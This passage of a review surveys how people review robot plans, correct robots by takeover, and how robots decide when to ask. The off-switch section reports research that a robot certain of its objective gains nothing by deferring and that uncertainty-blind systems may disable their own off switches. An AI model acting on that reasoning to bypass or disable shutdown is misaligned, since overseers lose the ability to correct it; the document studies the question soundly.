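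The method assumes that the robot knows what the person believes and that people can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* calls the first assumption unrealistic, since describing all of one's beliefs to a robot would be cumbersome. Even when both assumptions hold, the smallest explanation may not be the best one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally small, and that people in one study valued them differently.

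The corrections also all go from the robot to the person, although the robot may be the one that is wrong. If the hospital has just fitted drawers that close by themselves, the pharmacist is right to object. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, describe a decision-support system that lets the person reject individual parts of an explanation. In their example, the system's plan includes alerting one fire chief before sending out large engines and another before sending out rescuers. The commander accepts the second requirement and rejects the first, and the system then plans with the commander's version.

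In Bara and colleagues' block-building game, models predicted which steps the partner was missing far better than which steps the player was missing. A planner may likewise be better at telling a reviewer what the reviewer doesn't know than at working out what it needs to ask.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method with students in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where rubble had made the commander's map out of date. In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Participants with no length limit mostly marked every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many participants also wrote comments, some of which compared the costs of alternative routes, which suggests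 they did not always find map corrections sufficient.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best one or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for explanations usually judged the routes correctly, and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. They asked less often when the route was the best on their own map, though still about a third of the time. Routes that matched their expectations had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 facts to explain.

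Participants had been warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, but the study included no such routes. It therefore shows that explanations can help people recognise a good plan, but not that they help people reject a faulty one. More trust was a reasonable response to a robot whose plans always worked. The study does not show whether the same explanations would also have raised trust in a robot with a wrong map.

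### What happened when people reviewed plans

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues) compared two ways of involving a coordinator in a disaster response. Players in an outdoor game ran around a university campus, carrying virtual targets to safety before a radioactive cloud reached them. Each target required two players with particular roles; fuel, for example, required a soldier and a transporter. A planning program paired the players and assigned their targets.

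In the first version, "on-the-loop", the program sent assignments straight to the players. Coordinators at headquarters watched and could intervene only by text message. In the "in-the-loop" version, a coordinator decided when to request a plan, could edit it or keep particular assignments unchanged, and had to approve it before the players saw it. Each version had two game sessions.

| Result | Coordinator on the loop | Coordinator in the loop |
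|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Assignments completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of targets brought to safety | 71.8% | 70% |

The first version's program often split up teams to shorten their routes. Players followed 91% of assignments that kept an existing team together, but only half of those that formed new teams after a task was finished and 22% of those that interrupted a task. The program did not account for the time that players spent arguing or looking for new partners. Coordinators could see such problems but had little influence, and players carried out only 5 of the coordinators' 16 instructions about tasks.

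When plans needed a coordinator's approval, the coordinator could remove disruptive assignments before anyone received them. In one case, two players were already heading for a target but had not pressed the "accept" button, so the program tried to redirect them. The coordinator noticed, kept them on their task and asked for a new plan for everyone else.

Review was clearly associated with fewer wasted instructions, but not with a larger share of targets saved. Some teams in the first version had rescued targets without formally accepting the assignment, so an ignored instruction did not always mean a failed rescue. Fischer and colleagues also warn that the two versions had different players and that the later one had a better interface, including a map of each player's current task. Because of these differences, the results can't isolate the effect of approval.

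Grover and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which the person writes the plan and the software reviews it. They had designed RADAR for fire chiefs, who are hard to recruit for experiments, so they built a similar system, iPass, for students planning their degrees. A valid plan had to satisfy rules about credits, required courses, specialisation and the choice of supervisors. Each of the 56 participants made two plans, with 20 minutes for each.

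One group could only check whether a finished plan was valid. A second could also use validation, which identified the broken rule, such as a missing prerequisite. A third could instead ask the software to complete a partial plan, and a fourth had both features. Only the fourth group was significantly faster than the first.

Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times on average, then deleted many of the courses the software added. They were still among the most satisfied with their final plans, so a flawed draft seems to have been a useful starting point. They rarely opened the explanations, averaging 0.14 times in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 times in the group with both features. The explanations assumed that students knew none of the rules, so much of the content may have been obvious to them.

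In their written comments, students without validation asked for a tool that would identify their mistakes, while students with both features asked for suggestions that better matched their preferences. This suggests a sensible division of work in which the software checks the rules and students think about which valid plan they want.

Many AI programming tools now have a "plan mode", in which the agent writes a plan for the user to review before it changes any code. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built one for Microsoft Excel (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). The agent asks about unclear requests, then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Users can edit or reorder the steps, or run the first few and inspect the spreadsheet before continuing. For example, someone making a household budget might delete a debt payments category they don't need and ask for a chart.

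Each of the 24 participants worked both with plan mode and with an agent that started immediately. With plan mode, they answered more questions beforehand and made fewer corrections afterwards. They also rated plan mode better for creativity and collaboration, but the final spreadsheets were not notably different.

The fact that people like a tool is therefore weak evidence that it improves their decisions. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, a study of 66 people solving sliding-block puzzles. Participants viewed the AI more favourably when it offered help after a pause of a length they had set than when they had to press a button for help, but they performed about equally well either way.

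### Can review make plans worse?

Critics of plan review argue that people approve plausible but faulty plans and make good ones worse. Both happened in the disaster game. Coordinators sometimes approved assignments quickly and without discussion, which broke up teams unnecessarily. At the start of one session, a coordinator called the program's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four assignments with targets close to the radioactive cloud. Two players "died" in the attempt, and only one of the three new assignments succeeded.

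Research on newer agents gives some support to the first half of the objection. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues on people's tendency to misjudge how far to trust incorrect plans that look plausible. The coordinator who prevented an unnecessary interruption and the drivers who adjusted Perseverance's route near the sand count against the objection. In both cases, the reviewer had information that the planner lacked. The coordinator who sent players towards the cloud had a different strategy but no better information about where the cloud would go.

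How much review helps depends on the planner as well as the reviewer. Let p be the share of plans that are faulty, d the share of faulty plans that the reviewer fixes, and s the share of good plans that the reviewer spoils. The share of faulty plans after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of faulty plans and spoils 4% of good ones. If 20% of the planner's proposals are faulty, review reduces the share of faulty plans to 11.2%. If only 5% are faulty, review raises it to 5.8%. Review lowers the share only when more than 6.25% of proposals are faulty, so this reviewer would improve a poor planner's work but make a very good planner's work slightly worse. Even then, review could be worthwhile if the faults that people catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce, such as a plan that might leave a rover permanently stuck.

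Software that checks people's edits can reduce how many good plans they spoil. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could comment on a coordinator's changes or simulate what would happen next. A warning that the new targets lay in the path of the cloud might have saved the two players. Showing the pharmacist both delivery times beside the proposed change would be enough, since putting the insulin first saves only ten seconds.

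An organisation can measure how many faults reviewers catch by mixing plans with known faults into a trial and counting how many of those plans the reviewers reject. The faults should include ones that only a person could notice, such as a patient who has changed wards, as well as broken rules that software could find. The trial should also include good plans that look odd, to measure how often reviewers make them worse. The trial needs to run at the pace of a normal shift, because people who approve plans all day may read them less carefully.

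## Letting people correct a robot while it is running

A hospital robot whose route was approved in the pharmacy may still need help ten minutes later, when someone leaves a trolley in front of ward 5. A person who sees the problem can stop the robot, steer it or take over. Engineers can then use a record of what the person did to train the next version of the robot's policy. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on robot arms, with tasks such as plugging in a cable or folding a towel.

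### What the robot can learn from each kind of correction

Suppose the hospital fits its robot with an arm that puts medicine boxes on a shelf, and the arm is about to put one down two centimetres too far to the left. People could respond in several ways:

| Channel | What the person does | What the robot can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Presses the stop button | Something it just did was wrong | What was wrong, and what to do instead |
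| Push on the arm | Pushes the arm to the right | The direction of the error | Why the box should go further right |
| Brief nudge | Uses a controller to add a small movement to the robot's own | The direction, size and timing of the change | How to do a task it has completely misjudged |
| Full takeover | Drives the arm until the box is in place | A complete way out of the situation | Which of the person's movements were good ones |
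| Rating afterwards | Marks the run as a failure | The run as a whole did not work | Which movement caused the failure |

People can push a robot without any equipment, and they may do so without meaning to teach it anything. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on learning a robot's reward from such pushes. But the same push can be interpreted in several ways. The nurse may want the box further from the edge, or next to the other boxes.

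Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed *FlowCorrect* around nudges because many failures are near misses. The person holds down a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves a hand, and the software adds a smoothed version of that movement to whatever the robot was about to do. It updates the correction about 15 times a second, although the policy produces new actions only about once a second. When the person lets go, the correction fades out. Nudging takes less precision than driving the arm to an exact position, but it would not help a robot that was heading for the wrong shelf.

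### One loop, from takeover to updated policy

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, describe a system called TIDE that updates a policy while the robot is still at work. They tested it on a two-armed robot with four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging up a towel and packing a chain into a box. The robot starts with a policy trained on recorded demonstrations, and the loop then runs as follows:

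1. The policy uses the camera images to choose the next 50 movements, which cover less than two seconds, and the arms begin to carry them out.
2. If the operator sees a problem, they take over with virtual-reality controls and move the arms from wherever they are. The software deletes any movements still in the queue.
3. The operator fixes the problem and returns control to the policy without restarting the task.
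4. The software records every movement and whether the person or the policy produced it. At the end, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded, and the software discards failed runs.
5. The software labels each stretch of 50 movements "human" or "policy", and leaves out stretches that contain both.
6. A training program updates the policy using the new data and the original demonstrations. After every five successful runs it issues a new version, which the robot adopts before its next run.

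The policy receives the source labels during training. When it later works alone, the software always sets the label to "human". The robot can therefore learn from its own successful movements without treating them as equivalent to the operator's.

In the screwdriver task, the operator controlled the arms for 3.69% of the recorded time, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes, but had to watch throughout. After training on this data, the robot completed an average of 80% of the task's steps without help. It completed 65% when Gu and colleagues trained it without the source labels, and 67.5% when they kept only the human stretches of the new data and discarded useful data from the policy.

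Updating the policy during the session made little difference to its final quality. TIDE completed only four more of the 80 test runs than a policy that Gu and colleagues trained afterwards, on data collected with a fixed policy. They did not repeat the training sessions to see how much the results vary. TIDE's practical advantage is speed, since each task's improved policy was ready within an hour of the first run. That required eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

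### Copying, penalising or weighting a takeover

Engineers also have to decide how to treat a takeover in training. Suppose the delivery robot drifts towards a trolley. The porter grabs the joystick, steers unsteadily while getting used to the controls, guides the robot round the trolley and hands back control.

HG-DAgger, a 2019 version of DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over, instead of having them label logged situations afterwards. The training program treats the porter's driving as a demonstration to copy, so the robot learns how to pass a trolley but may also learn the wobble in the porter's driving.

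*RLIF* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to earn more reward over a whole task. It treats the porter's decision to step in as a penalty, so the robot learns to avoid whatever made the porter step in. The program also trains on the porter's driving but doesn't rely on it being right, so the porter doesn't have to steer well as long as they step in at sensible moments.

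Sirius, also from 2023, copies actions but gives some more weight than others, using takeovers as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot. In this example, it would presumably give little weight to the drift towards the trolley and more to the steering around it.

Training a robot to copy people's corrections relies on those corrections being good, and penalising it when people step in relies on them doing so at the right moment. Developers have mostly tested these methods on simulated people, whose behaviour they had to assume.

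### Results from training on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method that combines corrections with reinforcement learning. An operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program to recognise from camera images when the task is done. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises, earning a reward only for success, while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck.

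The software stores demonstrations in one collection and the robot's practice attempts in another, and it stores the operator's corrections in both. Each training step draws equally from the two collections, so a correction has more influence than a practice attempt.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on six of the tasks. Both methods had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of corrections, and each success rate comes from 100 trials.

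| Task | Hours of HIL-SERL training | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into a holder | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

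The hours include pauses and computing time. They roughly measure human effort because the operator had to supervise the training, although the corrections became shorter and less frequent and eventually stopped.

Luo and colleagues also trained the robot with 200 demonstrations but no corrections. Its success rate was 48% on the memory card and zero on the dashboard, but still 100% on flipping an object in a pan, so only some of the tasks required corrections. A few tasks are too fast for a person to correct. To teach the robot to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers gave it 30 demonstrations and let it practise without takeovers. After 1.25 hours, it succeeded every time.

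HIL-SERL did less well in later tests. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. It averaged 84% success, with a human intervention rate of 54%. It reached only 90% on a USB task similar to the earlier one, so perfect scores after an hour or two are evidently not typical of every task and laboratory.

The company Physical Intelligence trained a much larger policy with a method called RECAP, described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and people rate each attempt. A second model learns from these ratings to estimate how close the robot is to success. The software marks an action "positive" if it improves that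 estimate by enough, and "negative" otherwise. It marks every human correction "positive". The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and engineers then run it with the mark set to "positive".

Each of two training rounds for assembling cardboard boxes included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with expert takeovers. Attempts were limited to ten minutes, so those with takeovers took at most 60 hours per round. The robot finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but its rate had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. For making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

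Some of the improvement came without takeovers. After two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues' robot finished 50% more items per hour. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier policy often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers regard takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes. They warn that takeovers disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even among experts, and do little to improve subtle things such as speed.

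### How real people correct robots

Teegavarapu and colleagues directly tested the usual assumptions about people. Eight participants familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 40,000 corrected steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task to estimate how good any action was and how close the robot was to finishing.

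The real participants stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose it. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps was worse. Many simulated people instead step in as soon as the robot chooses a bad action.

Their corrections were often poor. On a scale where 1 is the best available action and 2 means that reaching the goal takes twice as long, corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrected steps, depending on the participant. Sometimes the person was following another strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

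The study's protocol weakens the finding about timing, because it had participants step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions put it that way, they would naturally have waited for a stall. A rule based on stalled progress also predicted individual takeovers poorly, catching 61% of them, with about five in six of its alarms false. A rule based on bad actions did worse, catching 45%, with about eight in nine alarms false.

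The choice of simulated person still affected which algorithm looked best. When four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, the resulting ranking matched the one from simulations that used the stalled-progress rule. Simulated people who reacted to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was with real people, so a developer who relied on that simulation could have chosen the wrong method.

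*ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, supports the finding about quality. Operators wore motion-capture equipment to control the robot's whole body, including its hands. Even skilled operators began a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hand back or adjusting to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger did worse than the robot's initial policy on both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, and it often hesitated as the operators had.

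*ROVE* separates this adjustment period from the useful recovery that follows, and uses a learned estimate of progress to decide which actions to favour. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard was 65% when the penalty for needing help came at the end of the adjustment period and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. The difference was three runs in 20, which is only weak evidence that the later penalty works better.

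### Why imperfect corrections still help

A clumsy takeover can still bring the robot to a situation it would rarely reach by itself, such as having the panel lined up with the dashboard. The robot can practise from there and find a better way to finish. That would explain why HIL-SERL needed corrections to learn the dashboard task, even though copying similar corrections produced a policy that failed more than half the time.

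The *Q-OIL* algorithm treats corrections as suggestions. It gives a small bonus to the actions people chose, so the robot tries similar ones, but success at the task still determines what it finally learns. Simply adding points for each corrected step would teach the robot to get stuck. If a delivery is worth 1 point and each corrected step earns 0.05, a robot that gets stuck, receives ten steps of help and then delivers would earn 1.5 points, compared with 1 for a robot that needs no help.

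Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping two estimates of future reward. One leaves out the bonuses, and the program uses it to evaluate where an action leads. The other adds the bonus only to the corrected action. The program therefore gives a high value to steering round the trolley, but not to driving towards it.

On three tasks with a real arm, the algorithm's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also helped a two-armed robot that already had a large pretrained policy. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 trials, while the best competing method never completed the task. Training with the algorithm took 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for the competing method.

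Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, take different information from a correction. They left a robot's original policy unchanged and trained a small module to adjust its movements. People corrected 8 to 10 runs of each task, and the researchers used those runs to answer two questions:

- When should the module act? The researchers trained it to recognise the five moments before a person stepped in. A version trained on moments during corrections never switched on in ten runs without a person, presumably because the person had already changed the situation by then.
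- Where should it look for better movements? The arm had seven joints, but people moved them in only two or three coordinated ways, which accounted for at least 96% of the corrections by squared size. The module searched only among those.

The robot then learned what adjustment to make by practising without help. Across stacking trays, inserting a marker and stacking cups, it succeeded in 27 of 36 trials, up from 12. With a module that copied people's corrections instead, it succeeded in 11, slightly fewer than with no module. In another test on identical situations, a copying module restricted to the same coordinated movements made a typical adjustment of 0.52 degrees, compared with 0.14 for the module that had practised. People's corrections showed where the robot had difficulty and roughly which way it should move, but they were too large to copy.

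Copying can still be reasonable when corrections are very good. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded. Before choosing a method, a hospital could test how well its porters correct the robot by having them recover it from a few typical problems and counting how often they succeed.

### From one correction to the next version

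A porter's correction is a posteriori input to one trip. It can affect later trips only if engineers use it to update the robot's policy. They decide which runs to keep, how to label them, which earlier data to mix in, and whether to change the whole policy or only part of it.

TIDE keeps only successful runs, which excludes many bad examples from the training data but also removes every case in which the person stepped in too late. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may bias the data. RECAP keeps failed attempts and marks their poor actions as negative, so the policy can learn from them too.

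Training on corrections can also make a robot forget what it already does well. Welte and colleagues measured this on an arm with four tasks: moving a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part. They picked four situations per task in which the original policy nearly always failed, and gave ten corrected runs for each. They then compared several ways of using the corrections:

| Policy | Success in the corrected situations | Average success at 30 ordinary positions |
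|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 160 | 49.8% |
| Whole policy retrained on corrections only | 144 of 160 | 36.7% |
| Whole policy retrained on corrections and some uncorrected successes | 147 of 160 | 57.5% |
| Small added module, trained on the same mixture | 134 of 160 | 65.0% |

After retraining on corrections alone, the robot did very well in the corrected situations but worse than before at its ordinary work. Testing only the corrected situations would have missed this decline. When the training data also included five successful runs that had needed no correction, average success rose above the original policy's.

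The added module leaves the original policy unchanged and includes a switch meant to activate it only where people gave corrections. The module works less well when nearby situations need different corrections. For one position of the cube, it succeeded only three times in ten because a correction for a neighbouring position pulled the arm the wrong way. It also failed eight times in ten when the robot had to pour from a smaller cup.

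Amin and colleagues protect earlier skills in another way, by starting each round from the original pretrained model rather than the previous round's policy and training it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this prevented the policy from drifting over several rounds. A hospital using this method would need to keep both the original model and the full record of corrections.

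The training method can matter as much as the recorded data. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-0*, trained policies for assembling computers using data that included robot runs with human takeovers. Copying actions in proportion to their estimated value gave a policy that needed human intervention 47% of the time and recovered from 44% of its failures. When the training method also considered an action's likely contact forces, the same deployment data gave a policy that needed intervention 24% of the time and recovered from 81% of its failures.

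### Operators, handovers and slow reactions

A robot that learns from one operator may adopt that person's habits. Singh and colleagues warn that when their module chooses to act may depend on who trained it. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single person for their tests on a real arm, so those results don't show how well the algorithm would work with several. Several operators may also have conflicting habits. If one porter passes trolleys on the left and another on the right, a policy that averages their steering will drive into the trolley. A hospital could agree on a preferred side first, then test the new policy on problems that a porter outside the training group finds difficult.

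A robot can move in unintended ways when an operator takes over. TIDE clears its queue at the handover because old commands could otherwise keep moving the arms for more than a second. In *ROVE*, operators match their posture to the paused robot's before taking over, and a filter smooths any remaining difference so that the robot's joints don't jerk. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a second pair of arms that copies their two-armed robot's movements, so an operator who grabs them is already in the right position.

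Corrections don't help if the person reacts too late. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres while someone takes two seconds to notice a problem and press a button. People who wait until progress has stalled will react even later, as will anyone watching several robots. Learning through practice adds to the risk because the robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *RLIF* suggests that expert supervision might make this safer, as with a safety driver in a car, but leaves the question to later research.

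The robot therefore needs limits that work without a person. HIL-SERL's low-level controller restricts the commands sent to the arm when the arm touches something, and Teegavarapu and colleagues confined their arm to a fixed box of space. A delivery robot could have a speed limit near beds and a sensor that stops it before contact.

Software can also make many of the corrections. The system by Lin and colleagues chooses whether to run the robot's policy, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or carry out a scripted plan for the task. It averaged 90% success on the same five tasks, with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. A person can still override it for safety, but would have very little to do most of the time, like the safety driver in the Uber crash.

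## Deciding when the machine should ask a person

A person can correct a robot only after noticing that something is wrong. The robot can instead ask a question before it acts. If it asks too often, staff would be quicker doing the job themselves, but if it asks too rarely, it makes mistakes that a single answer would have prevented.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a nurse tells the delivery robot to "bring the usual", and the robot estimates a 70% chance that this means item A. Bringing the right item scores 10 points and bringing the wrong one scores nothing. Acting on the best guess scores 7 points on average, while asking and getting a correct answer scores 10 minus a penalty for the question. The penalty covers the nurse's time, the delay to the delivery and, where many robots share the same staff, the delay to other robots' questions. Asking is better if the penalty is less than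 3 points. Those 3 points are the *value of information*, which is how much the answer raises the robot's expected score before subtracting the penalty.

This value depends on the robot's confidence, the consequences of a mistake, and the reliability of the answer. If the wrong item loses 20 points, acting without asking earns only 1 point on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), so the answer is worth 9. If either item would suit the nurse equally well, the answer is worth nothing, however unsure the robot is. A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" doesn't account for these differences. The answer is also worth less if the nurse is sometimes wrong. In the original example, a nurse who is right 90% of the time raises the robot's average to 9, so the answer is worth 2. If the nurse is right 70% of the time or less, the robot might as well rely on its own guess.

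The robot could also get its answers before the trip. Suppose 20 questions might come up, each with a probability of 0.1. Asking them all beforehand requires 20 answers, while asking as needed requires 2 on average. Asking as needed is better unless an interruption is more than ten times as burdensome as an advance answer. That is possible if answering in advance means ticking boxes on a form and the interruption calls a nurse away from a patient.

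### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A robot can benefit from asking people what they want only if it is unsure of the answer. A robot that follows a fixed objective is never unsure, because it treats the designer's formula as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the formula instead as evidence of what the designer wanted.

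In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes an objective that works well on lawns and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive into it if it follows her objective literally.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true objective is w, the probability that Alice writes the objective v is proportional to

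exp(β × V(v, w))

Here V(v, w) is how good, judged by w, the behaviour that v produces in Alice's test environment is, and β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wanted from what she wrote. "Lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" lead to the same behaviour in a test environment without lava, so what Alice wrote is no evidence for either. The robot remains unsure about lava but can be fairly sure about grass.

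For a hospital robot, the equivalent of lava might be a wet floor. Suppose the designer penalised travel time and tested only on dry floors. The route across the wet floor takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 90. The robot considers it equally likely that crossing is harmless and that it is as bad as a 100-second delay. Counting that risk, crossing is equivalent to 110 seconds on average, so the robot should take the detour. If it could ask a person whether crossing is harmless, it would expect to cross half the time and take the detour otherwise, for an average of 75 seconds, which is 15 seconds less than always taking the detour.

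Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the cautious option in a simulated grid of grass, dirt and lava. Their robot avoided places whose value differed widely between plausible objectives. It stayed out of the lava even when the designer had not given it a category for lava. But a robot that avoids every unfamiliar floor without asking about it never learns which ones are safe. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also requires knowing which objectives the designer could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each.

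### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied similar reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

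Suppose the robot is deciding whether to enter a ward at night. It estimates an 80% chance that entering gains 10 points and a 20% chance that entering loses 20. Entering immediately earns 4 points on average. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, it enters only when entering is worthwhile and earns 8 points on average, 4 more than if it enters immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting is never negative when the person decides correctly, and is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. They point out that this gain is a form of the value of information.

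Waiting helps only if the person's decisions depend on what the action is really worth. If the person decided by coin toss, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. In the ward example, waiting is still slightly better than acting (4.4 points against 4) when the person decides wrongly 30% of the time. If the person is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot should enter without waiting. In the paper's own example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

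A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points gains nothing by waiting, and loses those points whenever the person wrongly refuses. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person's reasoning is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that systems built on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty may disable their own off switches.

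The game also has no penalty for waiting. If waiting for permission carried a penalty of more than 4 points, the robot in the ward example would do better by going straight in. The argument therefore supports deferring to people only when their answer is worth the delay. A designer who wants the robot to wait regardless has to add a rule requiring it.

### Learning what someone wants while helping them

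De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, draw on Shah and colleagues (2020) to argue that an assistant should learn what a person wants while carrying out the task, rather than beforehand. It can then concentrate on the uncertainties that matter for its next decisions. For example, a robot that has to fetch one of two drugs from the pharmacy can set off first and ask which one on the way. If the nurse cancels the order before the robot asks, no question is needed.

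De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that makes suggestions ("have you considered doing this?") and leaves the decision to the person. The assistant infers the person's goals and biases from whether they accept each suggestion. It chooses suggestions based on both how useful they are and how much the response would reveal. In tests with simulated people planning a day trip or managing inventory, this worked better than learning their preferences first and then automating the task. Letting the assistant also act on its own improved the results further, but gave up some of the safety of leaving decisions to people.

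In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. The assistant has to infer this from what the human does. Earlier studies usually had only a handful of possible goals.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the idea up to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Only the human could see the design. Each correct change to a block earned a point, and each incorrect one lost a point. A standard reinforcement learning program learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the design and the human's next moves, and the assistant is trained with a search program that uses these predictions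 to plan.

A simulated human needed an average of 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved only about four actions. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

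These results depend on the simulated human used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues based it on 18 recorded sessions with five people and added a planning program, because a model that only imitated people built houses more slowly than they do. They warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real users. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words, because it could only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing and watch. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a chat assistant trained in this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they left that for future work.

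Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games played over many rounds. Suppose a nurse can press a call button once, press it twice or hold it down, and a robot can bring one of three items. They haven't agreed what the signals mean, so they have to develop a code as they go. In each round, the nurse knows which item is needed and the robot sees only the signal, but both find out how well the delivery worked.

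Over T rounds, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward of the best code chosen in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a way to announce changes to the code, the shortfall grows only as √T. In both cases, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be different are in fact the same.

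The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With three signals and three items, and the constants that the formula leaves out set to 1, the shortfall exceeds the guaranteed reward until the nurse has called more than ten billion times. With the prior agreement, the number falls to nearly 20 million. These are worst-case figures, and real pairs might learn much faster. More seriously, the nurse has to follow an algorithm too, changing the intended code only rarely so that the robot can keep up. The nurse's needs can vary from call to call, but they can't depend on what the robot does. The guarantee also doesn't cover long tasks with a single fixed preference, such as building one house.

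### A working trigger, step by step

The examples so far assume that a robot that is 70% sure will be right 70% of the time. Language models are often more confident than they should be. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by comparing a model's confidence with its record on examples whose answers were known. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
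2. The model gives a probability for each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
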